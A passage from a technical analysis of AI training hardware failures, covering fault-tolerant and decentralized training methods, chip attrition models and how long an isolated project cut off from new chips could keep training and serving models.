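$$\frac{8 + 7 \times \frac{11}{12}}{18} \approx 80\%$$

With conventional restarts, effective training time would be 44%. (The paper prints 11/18 instead of 11/12, but only 11/12 gives its result of 80%.)

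The three-minute figure is partly a projection. In the test, handling the failure took about three minutes, and the returning replica then stalled the others for another 100 seconds. A power-smoothing feature and a software bug each caused 45 seconds of that stall. Meta had found remedies for both but had not repeated the test at full scale. With the measured stall included, the same formula gives an effective training time of 72%. The improvement also depends on how often the cluster fails. At one failure every 50 minutes, the rate implied by Meta's 32,000-GPU job, effective training time would rise from 80% to 93%.

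The full-scale test was too short to show whether the method harms the model. Meta examined this on 256 GPUs, with mixture-of-experts models that use three billion weights per token. The researchers repeatedly removed up to three replicas, sometimes for 4,000 steps at a time. Progress fluctuated for a while, but the final models were about as good as the one trained without failures. Lowering the learning rate (the $\eta$ in the formula) while replicas were missing smoothed out the fluctuations. Salpekar and colleagues concede that extrapolating from 256 GPUs to 100,000 is questionable, but point out that developers routinely choose training settings this way.

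Smaller replicas would reduce the loss from each failure, but every replica needs enough memory for the whole model. Meta settled on 10 to 20 replicas, so one failed GPU still removes 5% to 10% of the cluster until a replacement is ready.

An isolated project would have to take replacements from its own cluster. At 3% annual attrition, about eight of its 98,000 GPUs would fail each day, so within days most of the 12 replicas would contain a failed GPU. The project could instead run 11 replicas and use the twelfth for spares. The spares would last nearly three years if each failure disabled one GPU, but only about four months if it took an eight-GPU server out of use.

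### Learners that do not wait for each other

Meta's replicas still exchange gradients at every step. DiLoCo, a method that Google DeepMind introduced in 2023, makes these exchanges much rarer. It divides the cluster into $M$ groups called learners, which start from the same weights $\theta$ and train separately for a number of steps. The learners then average how far their weights have moved:

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\left(\theta - \theta_m\right)$$

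where $\theta_m$ stands for the weights of learner $m$ after its local steps. A second optimizer treats $\Delta$ as if it were a gradient and uses it to update the shared weights. The original method saved bandwidth but did little for reliability, because every learner had to wait for the slowest one at each exchange.

*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* removes the wait by adding a central synchronizer, a program that keeps the shared copy of the weights and runs on ordinary CPUs, which fail less often than accelerators. The synchronizer divides the weights into 24 fragments and updates one per step, so each fragment is updated every 24 steps.

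The synchronizer can update a fragment once a minimum number of learners, called a quorum, have reported. In most of the experiments, the quorum was one learner. If time allows, the synchronizer waits briefly for more learners to report. It then merges their versions of the fragment and sends the result to all learners, which keep training in the meantime.

Learners that have done more work since the last update count for more in the merge. The weight given to a learner is

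$$\text{tokens} \times \frac{\text{tokens}}{\text{steps}}$$

A learner that processed twice as many tokens as another in the same number of steps therefore counts four times as much, and an absent learner is given no weight. After a short interruption, a learner resumes with its slightly outdated weights and catches up as new fragments arrive. After a long interruption, it copies the weights and optimizer state from a healthy learner, usually without stopping the others.

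The team simulated how much useful work clusters of different sizes would do:

| Arrangement | Goodput with 150,000 chips | Goodput with 1.2 million chips | Goodput with 2.4 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| One synchronous job, not elastic | 72% | 27% | 18% |
| One synchronous job, elastic | 88% | 58% | 40% |
| 8 decoupled learners | 98% | 88% | 80% |
| 16 decoupled learners | 99% | 93% | 86% |

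With 1.2 million chips split among eight learners, some part of the cluster was training essentially all the time. But each learner is a synchronous job on 150,000 chips, and it pauses when one of them fails. Decoupling keeps that failure from stopping the other learners but does not make the affected learner more robust, which is why the eight together reach the same 88% as a single elastic job with 150,000 chips.

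The failures were simulated, and the real training runs used thousands of chips at most. The simulation also assumes one interruption per chip per year, nearly six times the rate in the Llama 3 run. At Llama 3's rate, a cluster would need almost seven million chips to have as many failures as the simulated cluster of 1.2 million, and about 860,000 to match the column for 150,000.

An elastic job on 100,000 chips as reliable as Llama 3's should therefore lose well under the 12% in the table, and decoupling could save only part of that smaller loss. This assumes that elastic reconfiguration takes tens of seconds, as it does at Google. A developer whose restarts take minutes would gain more from decoupling.

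Models trained this way have performed about as well as conventional ones so far. The team trained a model with 5 billion weights on a trillion tokens while simulating the failures of 1.2 million chips. With eight learners, it averaged 69.8 on text tests and 58.6 on image tests, compared with 69.7 and 59.4 for elastic training. Results were also similar for models with up to 9 billion weights. With 16 learners, a model with 2 billion weights did slightly worse, so there may be a limit to how finely developers can divide a cluster. The team expects larger models to suffer less, but frontier models are far larger than any in these tests.

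Decoupling also helps a project that must use whatever chips it has. The team trained one model on a mix of two TPU types, in which the slowest learners were at least 18% slower than the fastest. When every learner had to wait for all the others, goodput was 84%. With a quorum of one and the brief extra wait, goodput rose to 100% and the model was about as good. Without the extra wait, the average score on image tests fell from 37.6 to 25.7, so the synchronizer cannot simply skip slow learners.

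### Training over scattered hardware

Methods that communicate rarely also allow training on machines that are far apart. Decoupled DiLoCo trained a model with 12 billion weights on eight learners in four US regions. Training ran about as fast as in a single datacentre, while conventional data parallelism over the same links was more than ten times slower. Home internet connections are slower still. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale* estimates that training a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 over such connections would take 5,000 years with conventional data parallelism.

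The largest training run over the internet with detailed published results produced Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion weights trained on 1.1 trillion tokens. In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) compare the run with two earlier ones, INTELLECT-1 (10 billion weights) and Psyche Consilience (40 billion). Participants in the Covenant run, called peers, could join and leave freely. Each needed at least eight B200 GPUs and held a full copy of the model. Peers trained separately for about 20 minutes at a time, then spent about 70 seconds exchanging heavily compressed updates.

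A validator program selected at most 20 updates per round. On average, 24.4 peers were active and the validator used updates from 16.9 of them, so others could usually fill in when a peer dropped out. When fewer peers took part than planned, training took more rounds but did not stop. An isolated project could also train for longer, but it would have no outsiders waiting to join.

Covenant-72B scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 65.6% for Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained in a datacentre on nearly twice as many tokens. But Llama 2 dates from 2023, and Clark (2026), in *ImportAI 449*, describes Covenant-72B as a model that would have pleased users in 2023 or 2024 but seems a little old-fashioned in 2026. Twenty peers with eight GPUs each make 160 GPUs, about 1% of the number Meta used for Llama 3. The run shows that training can survive peers constantly joining and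 leaving, but at a scale far below the frontier.

Two companies report work at a slightly larger scale. Macrocosmos' *Orion-100B* announces distributed pretraining with 100 billion weights. 0G says it reached 107 billion with its DiLoCoX framework, but presents this as a demonstration of the framework rather than a finished model that people can download.

Macrocosmos also criticizes the requirement that every peer hold a full copy of the model. The peer with the least memory then limits the model's size, and a peer that meets Covenant's requirements costs about $50 an hour. The alternative is to split the model across many participants. *Agora* (2026) describes a 40-day run that did this with 330 nodes, most of which had consumer GPUs. The run trained Pluralis-8B, a model with 8.6 billion weights, on 500 billion tokens, and no participant ever held all the weights.

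A full replica does not have to be in one building, or even run on datacentre chips, but the working nodes must together hold every part of the model. In DiLoCo and FT-HSDP, each learner or replica must hold a full working copy by itself, and contributes nothing if it cannot.

### Finding the faulty chip

All of these methods depend on identifying the failed chip, and this step matters more as recovery gets faster. *SCOUT* (2026), which presents a system for locating faults, argues that frequent in-memory checkpoints have shifted the bottleneck from lost work to diagnosis. Excluding the wrong chip also wastes a healthy one, which an isolated project cannot replace.

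Silent data corruption is the hardest case because it doesn't trigger a timeout. During the Gemini 2.5 run, the software immediately repeated any step with suspicious results and compared intermediate values from each chip. It repeated about 0.25% of steps, and 6% of those repeats revealed real hardware errors, which is about one error per 6,700 training steps. Google usually found the faulty chip within minutes, whereas earlier searches could take many hours. This test works only if healthy chips produce exactly the same result each time, so developers have to design their software to ensure that.

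Looser coupling does not solve this problem, because a learner with a silently faulty chip can still report on time, count toward the quorum, and pass wrong weights into the shared model. The Covenant team faced a similar risk from dishonest participants. Its validator checked whether a sample of the updates improved the model's predictions on a small amount of text, and the software limited the influence of unusually large updates. A project with ageing chips could use similar checks, though they would probably miss small errors.

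### How much of the contrast with inference remains?

Training clusters can be made almost as tolerant of stalls as inference fleets. A single chip failure no longer has to stop a run for long, and in Decoupled DiLoCo it should not stop the other learners at all. Google's elastic system has worked in a frontier training run, and Meta's method has passed a short test at full scale, but decoupled training has only been simulated at that scale. A developer with skilled engineers can therefore already avoid most of the lost time, even without decoupled training.

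A failure still tends to remove a larger share of a training cluster than of an inference fleet. In Meta's test, one GPU's failure idled 8,191 others, which together with the failed GPU made up a twelfth of the cluster. The same failure in a fleet of eight-GPU serving replicas idles seven others. The gap is narrower for models that need hundreds of GPUs per serving replica, and nonuniform groups could narrow it further. But training replicas are large partly because developers want to finish a run in months, and neither Meta nor Google has divided a large run into hundreds of independent parts.

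Training replicas also depend on each other, unlike serving replicas. Learners can postpone their exchanges, but they must eventually merge, because otherwise they would produce several less-trained models. Each exchange can also spread one learner's errors to all the others.

None of these methods restores the computing power lost when chips die. With good software, a permanent failure slows a training run instead of ending it, just as it reduces the capacity of an inference fleet. An isolated project would then lose the ability to train once its remaining chips were too few or too slow for a worthwhile run. When that happens depends on the kind of training, since reinforcement learning may need fewer tightly connected chips than pretraining.

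## When does a shrinking cluster stop being able to train, and when to serve?

The simplest model of a stock of chips without replacements gives every working chip the same chance of dying in the next month, however old it is. If $N_0$ chips work at the start and the attrition rate is $a$ per year, the number still working after $t$ years is

$$N(t) = N_0\,e^{-at}$$

For a project that starts with 100,000 chips, this gives:

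| Attrition rate | Left after 3 years | Left after 5 years | Left after 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% a year | 88,700 | 81,900 (82%) | 67,000 |
| 9% a year | 76,300 | 63,800 (64%) | 40,700 |
| 20% a year | 54,900 | 36,800 (37%) | 13,500 |

The 4% rate is slightly above the middle estimate of 3%, and the often-quoted 9% is close to the high estimate of 10%. A rate of 20% is above that range, but a project that is bad at repairing its servers could have it. That project would still have 13,500 chips after ten years, not far short of the 16,384 that Meta used to train Llama 3. At the low estimate of 0.5%, more than 97,000 chips would survive five years.

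### If the rate changes with age

A constant rate is convenient but probably wrong for old hardware. *Drive Failure and Lifetime Simulation in the Backblaze Drive Statistics Corpus, 2013-2026* (2026), a study of hard drives, describes a standard formula that allows the failure rate to change with age. The share of parts that survive to age $t$ is

$$S(t) = e^{-(t/\eta)^{\beta}}$$

where $\eta$ is the age by which 63% have failed. A $\beta$ below 1 gives the falling failure rate at the start of the bathtub curve, a $\beta$ of 1 gives the steady middle, and anything above 1 gives wear-out.

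If chips wear out with $\beta = 4$ and $\eta = 7.5$ years (illustrative values), 82% survive after five years, the same as with a constant failure rate of 4% a year. But after ten years only 4% survive, compared with 67% at the constant rate. A project that counted its chips only once, at five years, could not tell the two cases apart. Comparing annual losses would show the difference, because by then a project whose chips were wearing out would be losing them at 16% a year.

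The parts around the chip may well be the first to wear out. *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026) suggests that sudden chip faults occur at a roughly constant rate once early failures are over, but that capacitors, pumps and bearings fail at a rising rate. It also points out that machines installed together tend to wear out together. Most operators avoid this by replacing some of their machines every year, which an isolated project can't do.

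A shared defect could cause a sudden drop in working chips at any age. If one disabled half of the chips during the fifth year, on top of 4% normal attrition, the project would have 41,000 chips after five years instead of 82,000. Half is realistic because Oak Ridge decided to replace about 50% of Titan's GPUs, according to *GPU age-aware scheduling to improve the reliability of leadership jobs on Titan*.

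### One training run on fewer chips

Consider a training run of $5\times10^{26}$ operations, about 13 times as many as Llama 3 took. Epoch AI puts the peak speed of an H100 at 989 trillion operations per second. If a run achieves 40% of that speed on 100,000 such chips, it takes

$$\frac{5\times10^{26}}{100{,}000\times 9.89\times10^{14}\times 0.4}\approx 1.26\times10^{7}\ \text{seconds}\approx 146\ \text{days}$$

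With 64% of the chips, the same run takes about 229 days. With 37%, it takes about 400 days. With the 13,500 chips left after ten years of losing 20% a year, it takes about three years. Chip failures during the run usually add little time. At a failure rate of 9% a year, they would lengthen the 229-day run by about a week.

So losing chips lengthens training but does not abruptly end it. The project stops training when a run would take longer than it is willing to wait. The next table shows how late the project could start this run and still finish in time, allowing for chips lost during the run.

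| Longest acceptable run | Chips needed at the start | Latest start at 4% a year | Latest start at 9% a year | Latest start at 20% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 81,000 to 84,000 | 5 years | 2 years | 10 months |
| 1 year | 41,000 to 44,000 | 22 years | 10 years | 4 years |
| 2 years | 21,000 to 24,000 | 39 years | 17 years | 7 years |

The length of run a project will accept matters about as much as its attrition rate. A project that accepts a one-year run instead of a six-month run can keep training for more than four times as long. No AI chip has been in service for anything like 22 years, so the longest times in the table are not forecasts. Under the wear-out curve above, the project would have to start its last one-year run within about seven years.

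These figures also assume that the surviving chips work together as efficiently as the original cluster did. A smaller cluster stops less often and spends less time on communication, but it would still need enough working network equipment and reasonably well-matched chips.

### Memory floors and time floors

A job also needs enough chips to hold the model in memory. Training commonly takes about 16 bytes per weight: two for the weight, two for its gradient, and 12 for the optimizer state, which includes a more precise copy of the weight. A model with a trillion weights therefore needs 16 terabytes, or 200 chips with 80 gigabytes each, plus memory for the intermediate results of each step.

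Serving the same model at one byte per weight takes 1 terabyte of memory. Thirteen chips could just hold the weights, but 16 is more practical because it fills two ordinary servers and leaves 280 gigabytes for the KV cache. The minimum for both training and serving is lower with newer chips. Google's Ironwood TPU has 192 gibibytes of memory, according to Jouppi and colleagues, so the training state would fit on 78 of them and the weights for serving on five.

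In practice, time sets a higher floor than memory does for training a large model from scratch. A project could lose more than 99% of its 100,000 chips and still have enough memory to train a trillion-weight model. Epoch AI uses a rule of thumb that the operations needed to train a model are 120 times the square of its number of weights. For a trillion weights this gives $1.2\times10^{26}$ operations, which would keep 200 H100s busy for 48 years. Finishing in one year would take about 9,600 chips, or 48 times the memory floor. The larger run in the example above would take about 40,000.

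Mixture-of-experts models narrow the gap because they use only some of their weights for each token. Kimi K2, for example, has about a trillion weights but uses roughly 33 billion per token. At six operations per active weight per token, training such a model on 10 trillion tokens takes about $2\times10^{24}$ operations. At 40% of their peak speed, 200 H100s could do that in a little over nine months, though they would be unlikely to reach that speed with their memory so full. A project with a few hundred chips and enough time might therefore still produce a useful new model, but with less than 1/250 of the computing in the example run.

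Serving, unlike training, does not need a large cluster to finish its work in a reasonable time. A replica of sixteen chips can answer requests at normal speed for a small number of users, and more replicas are needed only if there are more users. After ten years at 20% attrition, the remaining 13,500 chips could still form more than 800 replicas.

### Fine-tuning, adapters and distillation

Several ways to improve an existing model fall between pretraining and serving. Fine-tuning continues training on a smaller, more specialized set of examples. If it updates every weight, it needs about as much memory as pretraining but much less time.

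Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, reduces the memory too. It leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them. For a matrix $W$ with $d$ rows and $k$ columns, the adapted version is

$$W' = W + BA$$

where $B$ has $d$ rows and $r$ columns, $A$ has $r$ rows and $k$ columns, and $r$ is small. If $d$ and $k$ are both 8,192 and $r$ is 16, the two small matrices have 262,144 entries in total, compared with 67 million in $W$. Only these 0.4% need gradients and optimizer state. A trillion-weight model with one byte per frozen weight would then take up about 1.06 terabytes, hardly more than it needs for serving.

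Developers have used this to train very large models on modest hardware. Updating all the weights of Kimi K2 by reinforcement learning takes at least 288 A100s with 80 gigabytes each. *How Mind Lab Trained a Trillion‑Parameter Agentic Memory* (BestHub) reports that the company Mind Lab trained the model by reinforcement learning with LoRA on 64 H800s. *Orbit Claims Single-Node RL Post-Training for Trillion-Parameter AI Models* (xyzlabs) reports that the Orbit training framework fits reinforcement learning for trillion-weight models on a single server with eight B200s. Both articles are second-hand, but the numbers are consistent with the memory calculation.

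Such training can improve a model substantially. LMSYS (2026) used reinforcement learning with LoRA on Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion weights, and raised its score on a 2024 mathematics competition from 43.3% to 76.7% in 12 hours. Competition answers are easy to check, so gains on other tasks may be smaller or slower.

Smaller models take very little hardware. In *PEFT-Arena* (2026), LoRA fine-tuning of a model with 7 billion weights took about 100 GPU-hours, including evaluation, or half a day on one server with eight H100s. A reinforcement learning run of 200 steps took about 200 GPU-hours. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) describes a larger project that adapted an existing model to Indian languages. It used about 35,000 H200-hours to continue pretraining on new text, 17,000 for fine-tuning on examples, and 763 for reinforcement learning. A cluster of 64 H200s could do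 all of that in about five weeks. The project used more GPU time in total, since these figures leave out tests and discarded runs.

Distillation trains a small model to imitate a larger one. In a common version, the large model writes answers and the small model trains on them, so part of the work is ordinary inference. Suppose a project trains a model with 8 billion weights on 100 billion tokens written by a much larger model. The training takes about 3,400 GPU-hours on H100s at 40% of peak speed, or 18 days on one server. Producing the text takes about 9,900 GPU-hours if the large model writes 2,808 tokens per second per GPU, the throughput LMSYS reports for Kimi K3. The comparison is rough because the two figures probably refer to different hardware, but most of the work could run on serving replicas.

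Distillation would be especially useful to an isolated project because the small model could run on a single chip, which would let the project handle more requests as its fleet shrank. The small model would usually be weaker than the large one. None of these methods fully replaces pretraining, because they depend on a strong existing model. A project that could only adapt its old models would probably fall further behind developers who kept training new ones.

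### Reinforcement learning is largely inference

Developers now rely on reinforcement learning to teach models reasoning and coding skills. The model attempts a batch of tasks, often several times each. A checking program or another model scores the attempts, and the trainer adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more likely. The updated model then attempts the next batch.

Generating the attempts is inference, and it takes up much of each training step. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier measurements of about 70%, 85% and over 90% of the step's time. In its own tests, the share was 49% with shorter answers and 58% with longer ones. *BatchGen* reports 60% to 80%. In *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026), the share was 81% for a model with 8 billion weights and 87% for one with 30 billion.

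The amount of compute used for reinforcement learning relative to other training varies even more. The CantoneseLLM project used 1,697 GPU-hours for its main reinforcement learning stage, compared with 327 for continued pretraining, fine-tuning and preference training combined. In the Indian-language project, reinforcement learning took less than 2% of the recorded GPU-hours. A project's ability to train on scattered chips therefore depends on how much of its training is reinforcement learning.

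Chips that generate attempts can work in separate replicas, just as they do when they serve users. If a replica fails, the project loses some unfinished attempts, which it can generate again. A project with only a few hundred well-connected chips could update the weights on those chips and generate attempts on thousands of poorly connected ones. The replicas need the new weights after each update. Sending a terabyte of weights over a 100-gigabit-per-second connection takes 80 seconds, while sending a LoRA adapter with 0.4% as many weights, at two bytes each, takes less than a second.

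The work still differs from ordinary serving because, in synchronous reinforcement learning, the trainer waits for the longest attempts before it updates the weights. The larger CantoneseLLM model averaged about 3,700 tokens per attempt, but a few attempts ran to the limit of 16,384 and took up most of the time. *BatchGen* found that the last few long attempts could account for 30% to 80% of generation time while most of the GPUs' capacity sat idle. Slow or failing replicas would lengthen these waits. Developers can avoid much of the waiting by letting replicas continue with slightly outdated weights, but Gholipour and colleagues warn that training on old attempts can distort the updates.

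### Losing the network before the chips

A working chip is of little use for large-scale training if it can't communicate with the others. Clusters connect their servers through switches, mostly over optical fibre, with a transceiver at each end of a link to convert between electrical signals and light. *SHIFT* (2025) reports that these transceivers fail more often than copper cables. It also cites figures from Alibaba, which traced 15.8% of its training failures to the network, including 6.7% to optics, and from Microsoft's Azure, which traced 8.3% to the network in one type of cluster. On Meta's 32,000-GPU job, Salpekar and colleagues attributed 5.3% of interruptions to switches and cables.

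These shares don't show how fast a network would decay without spare parts. The best figures for that also come from Alibaba. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) reports that 0.057% of the links between servers and switches failed each month, and that 0.051% of the switches nearest the servers had a critical error or crashed. That is about 0.7% of links and 0.6% of switches a year. Ferrero and colleagues cite a calculation in which each link lasts five years on average. That implies 20% of links fail each year, about 30 times the Alibaba rate.

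If links failed at 0.7% a year, 97% would survive five years, and chips would be scarcer than links in nearly every scenario. At 20% a year, 37% of links would survive, compared with 64% of chips at 9% attrition. Alibaba's 0.7% rate is more credible because it comes from production, whereas the 20% rate rests on an assumed five-year lifetime. Neither rate separates broken parts from faults that technicians can fix by cleaning or reconnecting a fibre.

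*Resilient AI Supercomputer Networking using MRC and SRv6* (Araujo, Chow and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer network design that tolerates missing links well. OpenAI and Microsoft use it in their largest clusters. It splits each GPU's network connection across four or eight separate networks and sends data by many routes at once. If a route stops working, the network card switches to others within tens of microseconds. With eight networks, a card loses about 12% of its bandwidth if one of its links to a switch breaks. Failed links between switches matter so little that operators give their repair low priority.

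In one run on 50,000 GPUs, a faulty transceiver repeatedly interrupted four links. Training slowed by about 25% for a minute, then recovered without a restart. In another run, on 75,000 GPUs, operators had to reboot switches four times. In the case that Araujo and colleagues show in detail, training slowed briefly when the switch failed, and the reboot itself had no effect on training. The job still fails if the card's own transceiver drops out, because that transceiver carries all of the card's links.

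When a link to a server stays down, OpenAI's operators take the server out of the job and report it for repair. An isolated project with no spare transceiver could leave the server in and accept a slower run. It could instead move the server to inference, since a replica that fits within one server needs the outside network only for requests and answers. The broken link would then reduce the project's training capacity but hardly affect its serving capacity.

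Switches are harder to replace than links, but a shrinking cluster may have plenty of them. In the eight-network design, about 6,100 switches can connect up to 131,000 GPUs. At Alibaba's failure rate, those switches would have about 38 serious errors a year, some of which a reboot would fix. At 9% attrition, the same cluster would lose more than 11,000 GPUs in the first year. As the project consolidated its surviving GPUs, it would free switches and transceivers faster than it lost them.

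This depends on being able to move the optical parts. A technician can swap an ordinary pluggable transceiver in seconds, according to ServeTheHome's *Broadcom CPO Reliability Testing with TH5-Bailly*. Co-packaged optics sit inside the switch, next to its chip, so repairing them can mean removing the whole switch. A Meta engineer quoted by Converge Digest worries that one such failure could disable several ports. But co-packaged links ran about five times longer between failures in Meta's tests, according to *VCSEL-based CPO for Scale-Up in A.I. Datacenter. Status and Perspectives* (2026). An isolated project might still prefer pluggable parts because it could salvage them.

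### Chips that no longer match

A cluster may have enough chips by count, but some may be in the wrong places or in poor condition. As the earlier calculations for tensor-parallel groups show, a few dead chips can make many healthy ones unusable. Arfeen and colleagues considered a cluster that failed three times as often as the Llama 3 cluster. With groups of 64 GPUs, the usable share of GPUs fell to 80% at the worst moment, even though operators repaired broken GPUs within days.

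Titan ran scientific simulations, not language models, but during its wave of GPU failures, users lost the practical use of the full machine while small jobs continued. Wang, Oral and colleagues analysed its job records from 2015 to 2019 in *Learning from Five-year Resource-Utilization Data of Titan System*. Larger jobs failed more often during the wave, so some users ran smaller jobs and others reserved one or two spare nodes. Among jobs on 10,000 nodes or more, the share that used GPUs fell from 58% in 2015 to 42% in 2016, then rose to 78% in 2017.

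After Oak Ridge replaced half of the GPUs, jobs that used more than 20% of the machine still failed too often because they ran on a mix of old and new GPUs. Oak Ridge then changed its scheduler to give the reliable GPUs to large jobs. In simulations, this increased the time that large jobs had on reliable GPUs by 33%. An AI project could do the same by reserving its most reliable chips for training and using the rest for inference, where one failure stops only one replica.

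### Sharing the chips with users

Commercial operators already move aging chips from training to inference. SiliconANGLE's *Resetting GPU depreciation* estimates that moving chips to less demanding work extends their useful life two- or threefold. But this practice relies on new chips arriving for training, so in an isolated project, each chip moved to inference leaves one fewer for training.

If the project keeps its serving capacity fixed, all the losses come out of training. Suppose it starts with 100,000 chips, always reserves 40,000 for serving, and loses 9% a year, which leaves 60,000 for training at the start. After five years training has 23,800 chips and is still losing them, so an example run that starts then takes about 27 months instead of eight. After ten years training has fewer than 700 chips, and shortly afterwards it has none, although 40,000 chips still work. At 20% attrition,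 training would run out of chips in less than five years.

Training would end much more abruptly in this case than in the simple model because the project puts serving its users ahead of training. It could instead limit its users, or serve a smaller model for a few months while it trained a new one. Some chips could also train and serve at the same time. *CTRL* (2026) runs the training and generation parts of reinforcement learning simultaneously on the same GPUs, because they put different demands on the hardware. The project would have to check that users did not notice the extra load.

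### Training can wait

Training tolerates interruptions better than serving does. Uptime Institute's *The operational cost of AI training failures* (2025) notes that users are unlikely to notice when a training run fails, whereas they expect a quick response from a live service. A training run can stop for a day or a year and resume from its last checkpoint. For a trillion-weight model at 12 bytes per weight, the checkpoint takes up 12 terabytes, which fits on a few drives.

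A project could therefore train whenever it had chips and electricity to spare. If the 229-day run stopped for eight hours a day while users were most active, it would take 344 days. The project could also pause training to make repairs, wait out a heat wave, or collect enough working parts for the next attempt. Even a serious breakdown might only delay a run, as long as the project could repair enough of the cluster to continue.

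A live service needs enough working chips for its busiest hour, plus some spares, so it can become unreliable well before the fleet is too small to run the model. A project can pause inference as easily as training if nobody is waiting for the answers, for example when it uses its models internally to analyse documents overnight.

However, long or frequent pauses can shorten the hardware's life. Turning equipment on and off repeatedly heats and cools it, which wears out optical parts faster, according to Cisco's *The Critical Role of High-Quality Optics in AI Networks*. Cisco sells such parts, but the effect is well known in electronics generally. Leaving idle machines switched on avoids this but may not stop other kinds of ageing. The defect in Titan's GPUs developed whenever they had power, even when they were idle.

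### Stripping dead servers for parts

Salvage could slow the decline more than any other measure. Suppose a server has five essential parts, each of which fails permanently at 4% a year. If technicians discard a server when any part fails, they lose servers at $5\times4\% = 20\%$ a year, and 37% are left after five years. If they can move every part to any other server, the scarcest type of part limits how many complete servers they can assemble. About 82% of the parts of each type survive five years, so they can keep about 82% of the servers running. The 4% and 20% rows of the first table could therefore describe identical hardware, with full salvage and with no salvage respectively.

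Real projects would fall somewhere in between. Technicians can easily move memory modules, drives, power supplies, network cards and pluggable transceivers. Moving a GPU between boards is more delicate, and replacing a component soldered to the GPU's own board takes specialized equipment. Salvage also works best when the servers are identical, but owning several types of chip protects against a defect shared by all chips of one type. Nor does salvage add to the supply of the scarcest part. If GPUs fail faster than everything else, the project will accumulate spare power supplies it can't use.

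### Running chips cooler or slower

Keeping hardware cooler probably helps it last longer. Titan's GPUs lasted longer close to the cool air, and *SSH-Net* (2026) found that those at the bottom of each cabinet took longer to fail than those at the top, for both main types of failure. Cisco reports that heat also makes transceivers fail more often. As servers fail, a project could spread out the remaining ones and use the freed cooling capacity to keep them cooler, but spreading them out would conflict with keeping tightly connected chips close together.

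Running chips slower would reduce heat and electrical stress, but the evidence that it makes GPUs last longer is thin. In *Datacenter GPU service life can be surprisingly short*, Shilov attributes the advice to run them slower to the same unnamed Google architect who gave the doubtful lifespan estimate of one to three years. Nobody has published a curve relating an AI chip's speed to its lifespan.

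Suppose that running chips at 80% speed cuts attrition from 9% to 4.5% a year. The slower fleet has less total capacity for the first five years, then more, because more of its chips survive. It takes about 11 years to catch up in total work done. A project that wanted to train one more model would therefore do better to run its chips at full speed. One that mainly wanted to keep its models available for a decade or more would have reason to slow its chips down early, if slower chips do last that much longer.

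## How long could an isolated project keep running models it can no longer replace?

Steady chip losses alone would let a large project serve its models for a very long time. Suppose a project starts with 100,000 chips and its staff can regroup the survivors freely. One replica of a trillion-weight model needs 16 chips, and 100 replicas need 1,600. At a constant attrition rate $a$, the time until only $N_{\min}$ of the original $N_0$ chips still work is

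$$t=\frac{1}{a}\ln\frac{N_0}{N_{\min}}$$

The next table compares this with the latest date at which the same project could start the example training run and finish it within a year. The last row uses the illustrative wear-out curve from the previous section, in which most chips fail when they are five to ten years old.

| Attrition | Latest start of a one-year training run | 100 serving replicas left | One serving replica left |
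|---|---|---|---|
| 4% a year | 22 years | 103 years | 218 years |
| 9% a year | 10 years | 46 years | 97 years |
| 20% a year | 4 years | 21 years | 44 years |
| Wear-out curve | 7 years | 11 years | 13 years |

Something other than steady chip failures will end the service before the longest times are reached, so those times are not forecasts. Inference's advantage over training also shrinks if chips wear out together. Serving outlasts the last training run by more than 80 years when chips fail at a steady 9% a year, but by only about five years under the wear-out curve.

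### What the project can still get

Isolation can be partial or complete. A supplier might refuse to sell chips but still sell fans and cables, while a blockade might cut off all supplies, including electricity.

| What the project cannot get | What runs short first | When serving suffers |
|---|---|---|
| New chips | GPUs that nobody can repair | After a decade or more |
| New chips and spare parts | The scarcest part in each server, or shared cooling and power equipment | After some years |
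| Chips, parts and outside technicians | Skill at diagnosing and repairing faults | After some years, sooner if the staff have never repaired a GPU |
| All of these and outside power | Fuel or stored electricity | Within days, unless the project generates its own power |

The times are rough judgements based on the failure data, apart from the last, which has nothing to do with chips.

Chinese owners of banned Nvidia GPUs are already close to the first situation. The United States banned sales of the A100 and H100 to China in September 2022, but many reached the country anyway. BNN Bloomberg's *In China, repair demand for banned Nvidia AI chipsets booms* (2025) reports that about a dozen small companies now repair them. Pakistan Today's *China’s underground Nvidia chip repair industry booms amid US export bans* reports that one company in Shenzhen says it can repair up to 200 AI chips a month,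 and that another charges $1,400 to $2,800 per GPU. At the middle attrition rate of 3% a year, a project with 100,000 chips would have about 250 failures a month, which a workshop with 25% more capacity than the Shenzhen company could handle.

People in this trade told reporters that an Nvidia GPU generally runs for two to five years before it needs repair. Taken as an average, that means 20% to 50% of GPUs fail each year, well above even the high estimate of 10%. Repairers see the GPUs that break and not the ones that keep working, so they probably overestimate the rate. Some of these GPUs have also run around the clock for years. But even such a high rate would be bearable for a project with good technicians, because

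$$\text{attrition} = \text{failure rate}\times(1-\text{share repaired})$$

If technicians fixed nine out of ten broken GPUs, a failure rate of 20% to 50% would become an attrition rate of 2% to 5%. Nobody has published the share that the Chinese workshops fix, so nine in ten is only an example.

Nvidia says that running restricted chips without full support is not viable in the long term, and that only Nvidia and its approved partners can provide the necessary service (Williams, *Potentially tens of thousands of faulty Nvidia AI chips*). Nvidia has an obvious interest in that conclusion, and its warning is more plausible for a big training cluster, which needs thousands of servers and a demanding network to work together, than for servers that each run a model alone.

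Once spare parts stop arriving too, the project has to repair its servers with parts from dead ones. Salvage can keep most of the fleet running for years, as the previous section calculated, but it works less well for the building's power and cooling equipment. A datacentre has thousands of interchangeable power supplies but only a few large transformers and chillers, so one failed transformer can cut power to thousands of working chips. As the fleet shrinks, it needs less power and cooling each year, which frees some of the equipment to serve as a reserve.

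Losing outside technicians matters most if the project has always relied on them. IBM's vendor usually repaired the company's broken GPU boards, for example, so IBM's own staff may have had little practice. By the formula above, attrition is five times as high if half of all broken GPUs are fixed instead of nine-tenths. Software can also stop working when its licences are not renewed, as happened in the Solar Open cluster. A project that expects isolation should check in advance that nothing it uses needs permission from a vendor's server.

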